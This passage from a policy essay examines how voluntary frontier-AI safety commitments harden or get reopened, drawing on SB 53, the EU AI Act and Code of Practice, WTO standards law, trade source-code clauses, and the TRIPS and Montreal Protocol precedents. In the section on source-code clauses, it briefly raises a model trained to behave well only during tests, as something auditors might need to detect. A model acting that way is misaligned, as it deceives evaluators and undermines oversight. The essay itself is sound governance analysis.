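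The deadlines could still have some effect. Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, which is much easier than judging whether its controls are "robust". The task force can also press companies in ways not written into the accord, since the director of national intelligence chairs it and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is one of its leaders. Foreign governments and worried customers have no such influence. This pressure depends on officials' priorities, however, and a new administration could lose interest or demand more.

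### Whether copying locks a commitment in

A practice that everyone adopts can become hard to abandon even if no law requires it. In 2023, Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top" in which companies copied one another's safeguards. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

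But copying can also spread weaker rules. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten developers have all promised the same expensive safeguard. Each values its reputation for keeping the promise at 3.5 points, but while it does so, it loses 1 point of business to every rival that drops the safeguard. If three drop it, the other seven lose 3 points each and still keep their promise. If a fourth drops it, the remaining six lose 4 points each and have reason to follow. Under these assumptions, a promise can look stable for years and then collapse after one more company leaves. Copying therefore locks in a strict rule only while enough companies keep to it.

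Anthropic widened its exception for competition in October 2024, and within about six months Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published frameworks with similar conditions. The timing is consistent with their having copied Anthropic, but all three companies faced the same competition and might have reached the same answer separately. OpenAI also attached stricter conditions to its clause, so it did not simply copy the wording.

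Within weeks of the change, Williams and Freund feared that other developers would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially on pausing, without adding anything in return. The accord of September 2026 is consistent with that fear. Five of its six signatories had accepted the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model whose risk they could not keep below their own threshold, and the accord has no equivalent. But it did not cancel the Seoul pledge, and a document about audits need not repeat every earlier promise. It also calls for broad outside reviews, which Anthropic had described as unworkable as recently as February, arguing that no well-established organisations existed to carry them out.

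Copying has done more to preserve the practice of having a framework than to preserve what a framework requires. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept the policy, the thresholds and the officer in charge, and added more reports. A company that withdrew its framework would stand out among a dozen that publish one, but few people outside the field would notice if it moved a security standard from its commitments to its recommendations.

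## How voluntary AI commitments harden

A developer can no longer rewrite a promise alone once someone else controls part of it. Legislators can turn the promise into a legal duty, and standards bodies can write it into a technical standard that governments have reason to copy. Governments can also agree in a trade treaty not to demand certain things from software companies. Such a treaty limits what a government can do to check or strengthen a developer's promises, though it adds nothing to the promises themselves.

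### California's law on safety frameworks

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights.

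For companies that already had frameworks, the main change is the duty to comply with them. If a developer's framework promises an outside test of every new model before release and the company skips one, California's Attorney General can now sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, the company mainly risked its reputation. The penalty is still small, since $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for these duties.

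The company can also delete the promise. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for a framework, and a company that makes a "material modification" only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define that term. The 30 days seem to run from the change, so a company might drop its promise of outside tests on 1 March, release an untested model on 2 March and publish its justification by 31 March. A court might read the duty to comply more strictly. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so the company could not legally lie about what it had done.

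California has therefore made it harder for companies to abandon their frameworks than to change the promises in them. The duty to comply may weaken those promises, since it gives companies a reason to promise less and use vague wording to avoid a breach.

State legislators can repeal or tighten the law by passing another bill, which would need a majority in both houses and the governor's signature. The original bill also needed only a majority vote, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Officials have less power to adjust the law. An earlier version let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed this power to answer the bill's opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the $100 million revenue threshold.

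From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the Legislature can make them. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the law would not cover that company until the Legislature changed the definitions.

Congress can reopen the question as well, without California's agreement, because SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it.

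### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same design. Large developers must publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, whereas California relies on its Attorney General to bring cases and its emergency services office to collect reports.

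The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, finds that SB 53 has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. The report predicts that California's first decisions, such as how detailed a framework must be, will shape the state's practice for years. It also warns that regulating a fast-changing technology too early may entrench ineffective policies.

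Each additional state that adopts a similar law makes the arrangement harder to undo, even though no state can stop another from repealing its own. If California repealed SB 53, a developer would still need a framework under New York and Illinois law, and would probably keep the staff and procedures it had set up for all three states. This resembles the increasing returns in Pierson's account of institutions. But a single federal law could remove all three duties at once.

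### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. These duties are broad, and the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in the details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the code in July 2025. On 1 August it declared the code adequate for meeting the Act's duties, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

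Much of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* resembles the frameworks that companies had already written. A developer that signs must set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards for each. It can go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

That last commitment is close to the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February 2026. The developer still chooses the criteria and makes the judgement, but must justify both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

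A signatory can revise its framework under these conditions:

- It records how and why it made the change, with a version number and date.
- It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.
- It keeps the framework at least "state-of-the-art".
- It assesses the framework every 12 months, or sooner if an incident or a change in its models gives it reason to doubt the framework.

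The third condition has no equivalent in California. A developer that moved a safeguard from its commitments to its recommendations would satisfy SB 53 by publishing its reasons. In Europe, the same change could still breach the code if other leading developers kept the safeguard. But if they all dropped it, the state of the art might fall.

Developers may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, but they must then show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the Act's duties. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* notes that the Commission considers a company's commitments under the code when it enforces the Act.

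The code has no fixed date for revision. Under the Act, the AI Office is to encourage reviews, "in particular in light of emerging standards" (European Union, 2024). The experts who chaired the drafting asked for regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases.

European legislators have since closed off one way the code could have hardened. The original Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. An amending law of July 2026 removed that power because, according to the Council of the European Union (2026), codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need this kind of approval. The Commission must still monitor the code and publish its view of whether the code is adequate.

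### How Europe postponed part of the AI Act

The same amending law delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts. The duties cover particular uses of AI and are separate from those for frontier models, but they were just as binding. Companies and governments got them postponed before they applied.

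| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 June 2025 | Poland brings a "stop-the-clock" proposal to a meeting of EU ministers |
| 3 July 2025 | Nearly 50 chief executives ask for a two-year pause |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes a delay |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reach a deal |
| 16 June 2026 | The Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
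| 29 June 2026 | The member states approve it |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law takes effect |

If legislators had not acted by the summer, the first of these duties would have applied on 2 August 2026. Instead, rules for standalone systems will apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into other products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Pressure came from inside and outside the EU. The US Chamber of Commerce backed the Polish proposal on the day of the meeting. Writing on its behalf, Helzer and Torres (2025) said the Act's obligations were unclear and already penalised small businesses. heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reported that executives from companies including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral signed the July letter. Mistral had signed the Seoul pledge a year earlier. The Commission at first declined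 to offer a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. But Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that the Commission's technology chief and several governments supported some delay.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the law as part of a wider campaign to cut regulation and make Europe more competitive. The two explanations are compatible, because late standards gave supporters of the Act a reason to accept a delay that some companies wanted anyway.

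This is good evidence that governments can reopen binding AI rules quickly. The change took effect about eight months after the Commission proposed it, and less than two years after the Act entered into force. No single government could have blocked it, because the member states normally decide such laws by a qualified majority of 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The TRIPS amendment on medicine exports took effect more than eleven years after members agreed on its text.

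It is weaker evidence about frontier safety. The executives had also asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, but legislators did not change the dates of those duties. They also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, concludes that nothing already in force was rolled back, which is nearly right. Legislators softened one existing duty, under which companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI. Companies now have to take measures to support that understanding.

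The episode also does not show that outsiders can reopen European rules. Foreign companies can lobby in Brussels, but governments outside the EU have no vote, and the proposal that became law came from the Commission.

### Standards under WTO law

Europe's missing standards show how much a law can depend on documents that legislators do not write. The main international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, describes them as private organisations in which national delegations have equal votes. Their standards are voluntary but become binding when a law refers to them. Signatories of the European code already recognise that they may be able to rely on international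 standards where these cover the same matters as the code.

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives such standards further force. If a government regulates a product and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, Article 2.4 requires the government to use it "as a basis" for its rules. A government may depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or a fundamental technological problem. Legitimate objectives include safety, national security and the prevention of deception. Under Article 2.5, if a government follows the standard for one of these purposes, a WTO panel presumes that its regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless the other side proves otherwise.

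The leading case concerned the labelling of tinned fish. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species caught mainly around Europe. Peru exported a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*, which an international food standard allowed sellers to call sardines if they added a word such as "Pacific" or the name of a country. Peru complained to the WTO and won in 2002.

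Applying Article 2.4, the tribunals found that the European rule was a technical regulation because it set binding requirements for an identifiable product. The food standard was relevant because it covered the same product, and Europe had not used it as a basis for its rule, because the rule banned a name the standard allowed. Europe invoked the exception for ineffective or inappropriate standards, arguing that its consumers understood "sardines" to mean only the European species, so the standard would mislead them. The WTO's appeals body held that Peru had to prove the standard was effective and appropriate, and found that Peru had done so, since buyers could tell from a label such as "Pacific sardines" what was in the tin. In 2003 Europe changed its rule to allow other species to be sold as "sardines" if the label also gave their scientific names.

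Three points in the case matter for AI. The appeals body applied Article 2.4 to the European regulation even though the regulation was older than the WTO, so a government cannot protect a national AI law simply by passing it before an international standard appears. But the burden of proof favours a government that wants to depart from the standard. And a developing country won the case by using an international standard to reopen a rule it had no part in writing.

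### Whether any AI safety standard qualifies

The agreement on technical barriers covers goods. A surgical robot that contains AI is clearly a good, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, which a different WTO agreement covers. Article 2.4 also applies only to technical regulations, which must set out a product's characteristics or how it is made. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own procedures, so it may fall outside Article 2.4.

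The next requirement is an international standard. In a 2012 ruling on American "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's appeals body held that a standard is international only if the organisation behind it is open to at least all WTO members. The Seoul pledge and the European code would fail this test. The joint committee of ISO and IEC has a much stronger claim, since national bodies from around the world can take part, and its members include Brazil, Egypt and India.

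The committee's published work covers terminology, the robustness of neural networks and guidance on managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. A government that required such a management system for AI products might have to base its rules on that standard. But the standard sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities and no safeguards for models that exceed one. The 2024 policy brief found that most work on AI standards was general, and that much more work was needed on tests and measurements suited to frontier safety. No published standard clearly fills that gap, so Article 2.4 does not yet determine the content of frontier safety rules.

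If ISO and IEC write such a standard, national standards bodies will be able to reopen it. A draft ISO standard normally passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so no country has a veto. Committees usually review a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. That is slow for a field in which a company may revise its own framework several times a year. Although each country has one vote, those that can afford to send specialists have an advantage, and industry leads much of the work.

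A weak standard could then discourage a government from setting a stricter rule. Suppose ISO adopts an automated quiz as its test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but Kenya requires a laboratory study with human volunteers before anyone sells a product containing the model. A government that challenged Kenya's rule would have to prove that the quiz achieves Kenya's safety objective. Kenya could cite Anthropic's trouble with such quick tests and would have a good case, but a small ministry might still copy the standard to avoid the dispute.

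### Clauses that protect source code

Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. Technology companies have long feared that governments would demand their code as a condition of entering a market and pass it to local competitors. Many trade agreements now forbid such demands, but they differ in how much discretion they leave regulators.

| Agreement | What a government may not demand | Main room for regulators |
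|---|---|---|
| Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), Article 14.17, in force since 2018 | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of import, sale or use | The ban excludes software for critical infrastructure, and a government may require changes to code so that it complies with the law |
| United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), Article 19.16, in force since 2020 | Source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, on the same condition | Regulators and courts may require access for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure |
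| EU–UK trade agreement, Article 207, applied since 2021 | Source code of software | Courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting the safety of users online may require access |

All three agreements also have general exceptions, which let a government defend some measures as necessary for aims such as protecting health. But the government makes that defense only after another government has challenged the measure, whereas officials can know in advance what a specific exception allows.

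Consumer groups and some legal scholars argue that these clauses hinder AI audits. If a regulator suspects that a hiring program discriminates, for instance, its inspectors may need to read the code to find out why. Under the USMCA, a regulator can demand code for a "specific" investigation, which might not cover a routine check of every new model before release. The exception mentions regulators and courts but not private auditors, whom a legislature may want to do the checks. The clause also defines an algorithm broadly, as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

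Software companies reply that "inspection" and "examination" are broad enough to cover ordinary supervision, and that countries need some protection against forced disclosure. They also point out that an auditor can learn a great deal by testing a program's behavior without reading its code.

The reply is fairly persuasive for tests of dangerous capabilities. The European code asks signatories to give outside evaluators access to their most capable models, to the models' written reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can use all of these without seeing source code. The critics have a stronger case on audits of how a company trained a model. An inspector checking whether a developer had deliberately trained a model to behave well only during tests might need the training code and data.

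Model weights do not look like source code in the ordinary sense, because no programmer writes them as instructions, but a developer might argue that they express an algorithm. No trade tribunal has decided whether they count as either, so a government that inspected weights would take some legal risk.

Governments can still stop source-code clauses from spreading. The United States had promoted them for years, but in October 2023 it withdrew its support for one in the WTO talks on digital trade, saying Congress needed room to regulate technology companies. The text negotiators settled on in July 2024 has no such clause. RCEP, a large Asian trade agreement, does not ban demands for source code either.

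Existing clauses are harder to remove, because all three USMCA countries must agree to any change. A country can escape a clause by leaving the agreement on six months' notice, but it would also lose its preferential access to the others' markets. The agreement expires in July 2036 unless all three governments extend it.

### How these routes compare with TRIPS

TRIPS lasts because any member can veto a change, leaving it means leaving the WTO, and countries have built other laws and treaties around it. The routes by which voluntary AI commitments harden share these features to varying degrees.

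| Rule | Who can reopen it | Who can block a change | What builds up around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS | WTO members | Any member, in practice | Patents, national laws and later treaties |
| SB 53 | California's legislators, or Congress | The governor, unless two thirds of each house override a veto | Compliance teams and similar laws in other states |
| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and member states | The Commission, by making no proposal, or a large enough minority of states | The code, standards and supervisory offices |
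| International standard | National standards bodies | More than a quarter of the votes | Laws and contracts that cite the standard |
| Source-code clause | The parties to the agreement | Any party | Further agreements with the same clause |

Source-code clauses in trade agreements most resemble TRIPS, because negotiators tie them to market access and each party can veto a change. They are easier to get out of than TRIPS, though, because a country can leave one trade agreement and remain in the WTO. National bodies can vote to revise an international standard, but changing the treaty rule on using such standards (Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement) would require the same consensus as changing TRIPS.

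The statutes rely least on vetoes to persist. They will depend more on the companies, auditors and officials who organise their work around them, and who began doing so only a year or two ago. A company that has already paid for audits and staff may even defend the rules against a lower-cost rival, much as patent owners defend TRIPS.

Like TRIPS, the trade rules on AI favour the owners of technology over governments that want to regulate it. A legislature can repeal, by ordinary vote, a developer's duty to follow its own safety framework, but a government that has promised its trading partners not to demand source code needs their consent to withdraw that promise.

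## Whether the TRIPS record carries over to AI

The case for applying the TRIPS record to AI is an argument by analogy:

1. A few states and companies are writing early AI safety rules that outsiders (states with little part in writing them) will live under.
2. These rules will harden as TRIPS did.
3. Governments corrected TRIPS only where certain features were present, such as a united coalition or an alternative supply.
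4. Outsiders in AI have some of those features and lack others.
5. Early AI rules will therefore be open to correction, but the correction will be partial and slow.

The word "only" makes the third step too strong. The least developed countries won their extensions without a crisis, and five related episodes cannot show that any other feature was necessary. But the conclusion requires only that these features made correction easier. The steps about AI are more doubtful than this one.

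### Who writes the rules

The United States attracted $285.9 billion of the $344.7 billion in private AI investment worldwide in 2025, or 83 per cent, according to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a Fudan University report. The rules also come from a small group. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, a commentary from the South African research institute SAIIA, reports that fewer than one in ten AI governance frameworks originate in the global south. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) found that the EU shaped much of even the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI.

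Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, argue that African states have to adopt norms written in Brussels, Washington and Beijing. They compare this to the legal codes of the colonial period and see the same bias in the WTO's intellectual property rules.

This is broadly right about frontier AI, but more countries are now writing AI rules and guidance. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for frontier risks, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, and India has issued guidance.

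Outside governments also have less legal leverage over AI commitments than developing countries had over TRIPS. TRIPS imposed duties on every WTO member, but each member also had a vote, so developing countries could block stricter patent rules and, in 2001, hold up a trade round that rich countries wanted. SB 53 and the Seoul pledge impose no duties on outside governments, so those governments' consent is not required.

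### Whether AI rules will harden in the same way

Negotiators locked in TRIPS by tying it to WTO membership, and the United States used tariffs to overcome resistance. Today's AI commitments have no similar backing, and many bind only the company that wrote them. The United States also has less reason to want a treaty. In the 1980s its companies wanted foreign governments to protect their inventions, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would mainly restrict American companies.

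McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, advise the United States not to accept any binding limits. They expect authoritarian states to cheat and doubt anyone could catch them. Nuclear inspectors can look for scarce or bulky components, but AI inspectors would need deep access to models and data, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant.

Their point about inspection identifies a real difference from TRIPS, since anyone can read a country's patent law. Their broader pessimism may go too far, because GCSP reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary said the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. But an agreement that narrow would be far from an AI equivalent of TRIPS.

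AI rules could still become hard to change because governments copy one another. South Korea's rules use about 10^26 computing operations as a reference point for the most capable systems, California's law uses the same figure, and a Chinese standards framework has a tier near it. Once several governments have written a number into their rules, each has reason to keep it to stay compatible with the others, even as better training methods make it a poorer guide to danger. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that wants an international threshold of this kind, says governments should review it as algorithms improve.

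A promise to review a rule may achieve little if nobody has decided what would justify changing it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) finds that prominent AI governance frameworks include ways to adapt but do not specify what kind of information should bring about a change.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for widely accepted standards "at the earliest opportunity", under a system centred on the United Nations. However, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) warn in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that international institutions often fail to adjust to new circumstances, and that an ineffective central body can survive and block better efforts. They think locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than leaving AI governance to many separate bodies.

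AI rules may therefore become hard to change, but probably less so than TRIPS and for different reasons. A legislature that has copied a threshold can change it without asking anyone abroad. This makes the rules easier for the governments that wrote them to correct, but it gives outsiders no say.

### What outsiders can bargain with

In the disputes over HIV drugs, Indian factories gave developing countries an alternative to buying from the patent owners. The nearest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Once a country has downloaded the weights, no foreign government can switch them off. SAIIA reports that Chinese open-weight models now account for more downloads worldwide than American ones. Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama.

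Open-weight models have limits that generic medicines did not have. Cai and Guan point out that developers usually release the weights without the training data, so users can adapt a model but cannot audit it independently. Users also need chips and engineers to run it. SAIIA adds that Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best systems. A downloaded model may therefore be well behind the frontier, whereas a generic HIV tablet contained the same drug as the original.

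An open-weight model also meets only some demands. A country can use one to avoid a foreign company's prices or restrictions, but doing so doesn't make that company's models safer.

A government with a large market can use access to it as leverage. The EU has spread its rules abroad this way, and Cai and Guan think India can gain influence from its own market and its digital identity and payment systems. But McBride and Thierer note that many AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers. If companies will withhold models from Europe, a smaller country that imposes strict conditions runs a greater risk of losing access too. It would also struggle to replace those companies, since American cloud providers control close to two-thirds of the cloud market.

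Few outsiders have much computing power to withhold. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa and 4,438 in the United States. Africa has about 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to SAIIA, while the United States and China together have roughly 86 per cent. Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity. A host government can evidently stop a large project, but Kenya's concern was electricity, not AI safety, and a developer that dislikes one country's safety conditions can usually build in another. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have more leverage because they can offer energy and capital.

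Abungu and colleagues suggested that countries whose workers rate and label AI outputs could raise minimum wages or taxes in that industry, which would make capable models more expensive to build. They conceded that the leading companies might just pay the extra cost. Those companies now raise far more money than in 2023, so this looks like a weak way to improve safety, though higher wages would still help the workers.

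Outsiders have the most votes at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly passed resolutions on AI for sustainable development and on helping countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 it decided to create an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Cai and Guan observe that such resolutions are not binding, and that poorer countries have the least influence in the bodies whose decisions have the most force. Bangladesh kept its TRIPS exemption through a UN vote because TRIPS refers to a UN list. None of the main AI safety rules similarly depends on a UN decision, though legislators might come to rely on the panel's findings.

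Coalitions have been more active. SAIIA reports that more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at India's AI summit in 2026, which called for wider access to computing power. That July, Brazil, Russia, South Africa and 26 other countries set up the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. China had proposed it, and the United States did not join. SAIIA also thinks that BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, can bargain collectively but cannot offer a common set of rules, because its members regulate AI differently.

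Cai and Guan also doubt that the global south will soon form a single bloc, because its members differ greatly in capability, depend on different foreign suppliers and want different things from regulation. Cai and Guan expect coalitions on single issues such as the price of computing power or data in local languages, but most cooperation so far consists of declarations and working groups. The TRIPS coalition was also mixed, since India had drug factories and most of the least developed countries did not. But its members agreed on a specific demand and brought it to a body that could grant it.

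Lack of expertise is another weakness. In April 2026 South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic references proved to be fabricated. The responsible department had used generative AI to write the draft and had not checked the results. The withdrawal also halted, at least for now, the draft's plans for a national AI commission and an insurance fund for harms caused by AI.

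### Outsiders with different aims

Developing countries mostly wanted TRIPS to require less of them. Outsiders in AI may want weaker rules, stronger ones or better access to the technology, and each aim needs cooperation from different people.

| Aim | Example | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Looser rules | Fewer tests for models trained in the country | Often nobody's abroad, because the government can relax its own law |
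| Stricter rules | Stronger safeguards against biological misuse in a foreign model | The developer or its home government |
| Access | Affordable chips or use of a frontier model | The owner, and any government that controls exports |

Access seems to be the most common aim. GCSP reports that India and many countries in the global south care mainly about who can use frontier models and on what terms. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025) recounts that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for common standards to address risks at the Paris summit in February 2025, but also for open-source systems and for help where computing power, talent and data are scarce. Cai and Guan write that, for many of these governments, flood or crop warnings and public health are more pressing than catastrophic risks from frontier models.

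The TRIPS record is a better guide to demands for access to AI than to demands for safety. When WTO members affirmed the right to issue compulsory licences, they left a government free to issue one at home and then find a willing supplier. But a government that wants a foreign laboratory to run more tests has to get someone else to act. Flexibility in a treaty would not be enough for that unless the treaty also placed a duty on the laboratory or its home country.

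The aims can also conflict. If outsiders persuade a developer to release its weights, nobody can cut off their access, but others can remove the model's safeguards. Developers in some of these countries could turn such models into riskier ones, so Abungu and colleagues proposed that governments there require risk assessments of this work, and approval before release if the risk looked severe. Outsiders that gain access this way take over some of the responsibility for safety.

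### The story that AI is essential for development

Abungu and colleagues think which aim prevails will depend partly on the narratives these countries adopt, meaning the accounts of a problem that people construct to win a policy argument. Besides the case of HIV drugs, they rely on the 2015 Paris climate agreement. India and others had argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth, and that the countries responsible for past emissions should make the deepest cuts. Under the final text, developed countries should take the lead with economy-wide absolute cuts, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards such targets over time.

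Abungu and colleagues warn that a similar narrative about AI could weaken safety rules. If governments come to see highly capable AI as crucial for development, they may support less demanding international rules to speed it up. They may also enforce data protection less strictly or keep labour laws lax to attract AI companies. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2018 report that already urged African countries to adopt AI, on the grounds that even a fraction of the growth projected for rich countries would transform African economies.

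The two historical cases support the warning better than the hope of using narratives for safety. In both, poorer countries argued for lighter duties on themselves. Besides a good argument, India had leverage in Paris because it was the world's third largest emitter and the agreement would have meant much less without it. Few outsiders matter as much to an agreement on frontier AI.

The development narrative is popular in 2026. Cai and Guan propose a regular summit on AI capability and development, and say that development must not become an appendage of the safety agenda. But they also call risk governance indispensable. South Africa's failed draft likewise combined ambitions for AI with protection against its harms. There is not yet evidence that interest in development has weakened any frontier safety rule.

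Abungu and colleagues recommend bringing these countries into negotiations early and making sure their officials understand the risks as well as the benefits. Early inclusion seems more valuable, because a government that has to force its way into the talks is likely to suspect that safety rules are meant to hold it back, and even well-informed officials may decide that growth is worth some risk.

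### Months instead of decades

WTO members agreed on the first waiver for medicine exports 21 months after Doha. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If AI talks took as long as the WTO's, models as capable as those that prompted the talks would probably be available from a second country long before the talks ended.

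Some patients died without treatment while governments negotiated over medicines, but correcting the rule could still help everyone who fell ill later. An AI model that helps someone start a pandemic, or whose weights thieves have copied, may cause harm that no later rule can contain. The argument's prediction that rules will be corrected, but slowly, is therefore less reassuring for AI than it would have been for patents.

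Speed also affects which mistakes people can correct. A company can fix an overcautious filter within weeks, and legislators can repeal an expensive legal requirement after a few years with little lasting damage. Safety thresholds set too loosely most need quick correction, but outsiders have the least power over them.

### The Montreal Protocol as a second case

The argument so far rests on TRIPS alone, and a single treaty might be unusual. Researchers on AI governance draw on many other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions work based on arms control and on the bodies that oversee civil aviation, assess climate science and run joint physics research.

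Several of these agreements suggest that states rarely amend treaties formally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that states have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. They have adapted the nuclear treaty through review conferences every five years, where parties agree by consensus on how to carry it out. WTO ministers did something similar at Doha.

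The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an exception. Its parties first agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and foams. They later agreed to ban CFCs in richer countries from 1996, with narrow exemptions for essential uses, and gave developing countries more time.

They could do this quickly because Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* provides for "adjustments", which need no ratification:

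1. The parties assess whether the existing limits are adequate.
2. The treaty's secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as it has a majority among developing countries and a majority among the others.
4. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

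If 100 developing countries and 50 others vote, an adjustment needs at least 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from the others. No single country can block it, and neither group can impose it on the other.

Developing countries did not have this protection at first. The original rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so the heaviest users could have blocked a change that most countries wanted. The 1990 London Amendment, published by UNEP (the UN Environment Programme), replaced that test with the two separate majorities. This gave countries outside the original bargain a say over future limits, a larger gain than developing countries have won from any change to TRIPS.

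| | TRIPS amendment on medicine exports | Montreal adjustment of 1995 | Change to a company's safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | In practice, every WTO member | Consensus, or two thirds with a majority in both groups | The company |
| Ratification | Two thirds of members | None | None |
| Whom it binds | Members that accept it | All parties | The company |
| Time from decision to effect | More than eleven years | Eight months | As little as the company likes |

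Parties adopted the adjustment on 7 December 1995, and it was due to take effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

The Montreal Protocol can also be slow to change. Adjustments apply only to chemicals already on its lists, and adding a new one takes an amendment that countries must ratify. This mattered for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Cihon and colleagues point out that the protocol had encouraged their use as substitutes. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the treaty in 2009, but the parties didn't agree until 2016.

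A limit on AI could cause the same kind of problem. Finke considers a cap on the computing power used to train a model, and notes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models that stay under the cap. Parties with a Montreal-style procedure could lower the cap within a year. But if developers found a dangerous method that the cap did not cover, the parties might need a full amendment.

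The HFC campaign is still encouraging for outsiders who want stricter rules, because two small island states with no power over the chemical industry started a change that bound much larger countries. But those states were parties to the treaty and could put a formal proposal to the other parties. Outsiders have no comparable right under a company's framework or the Seoul pledge.

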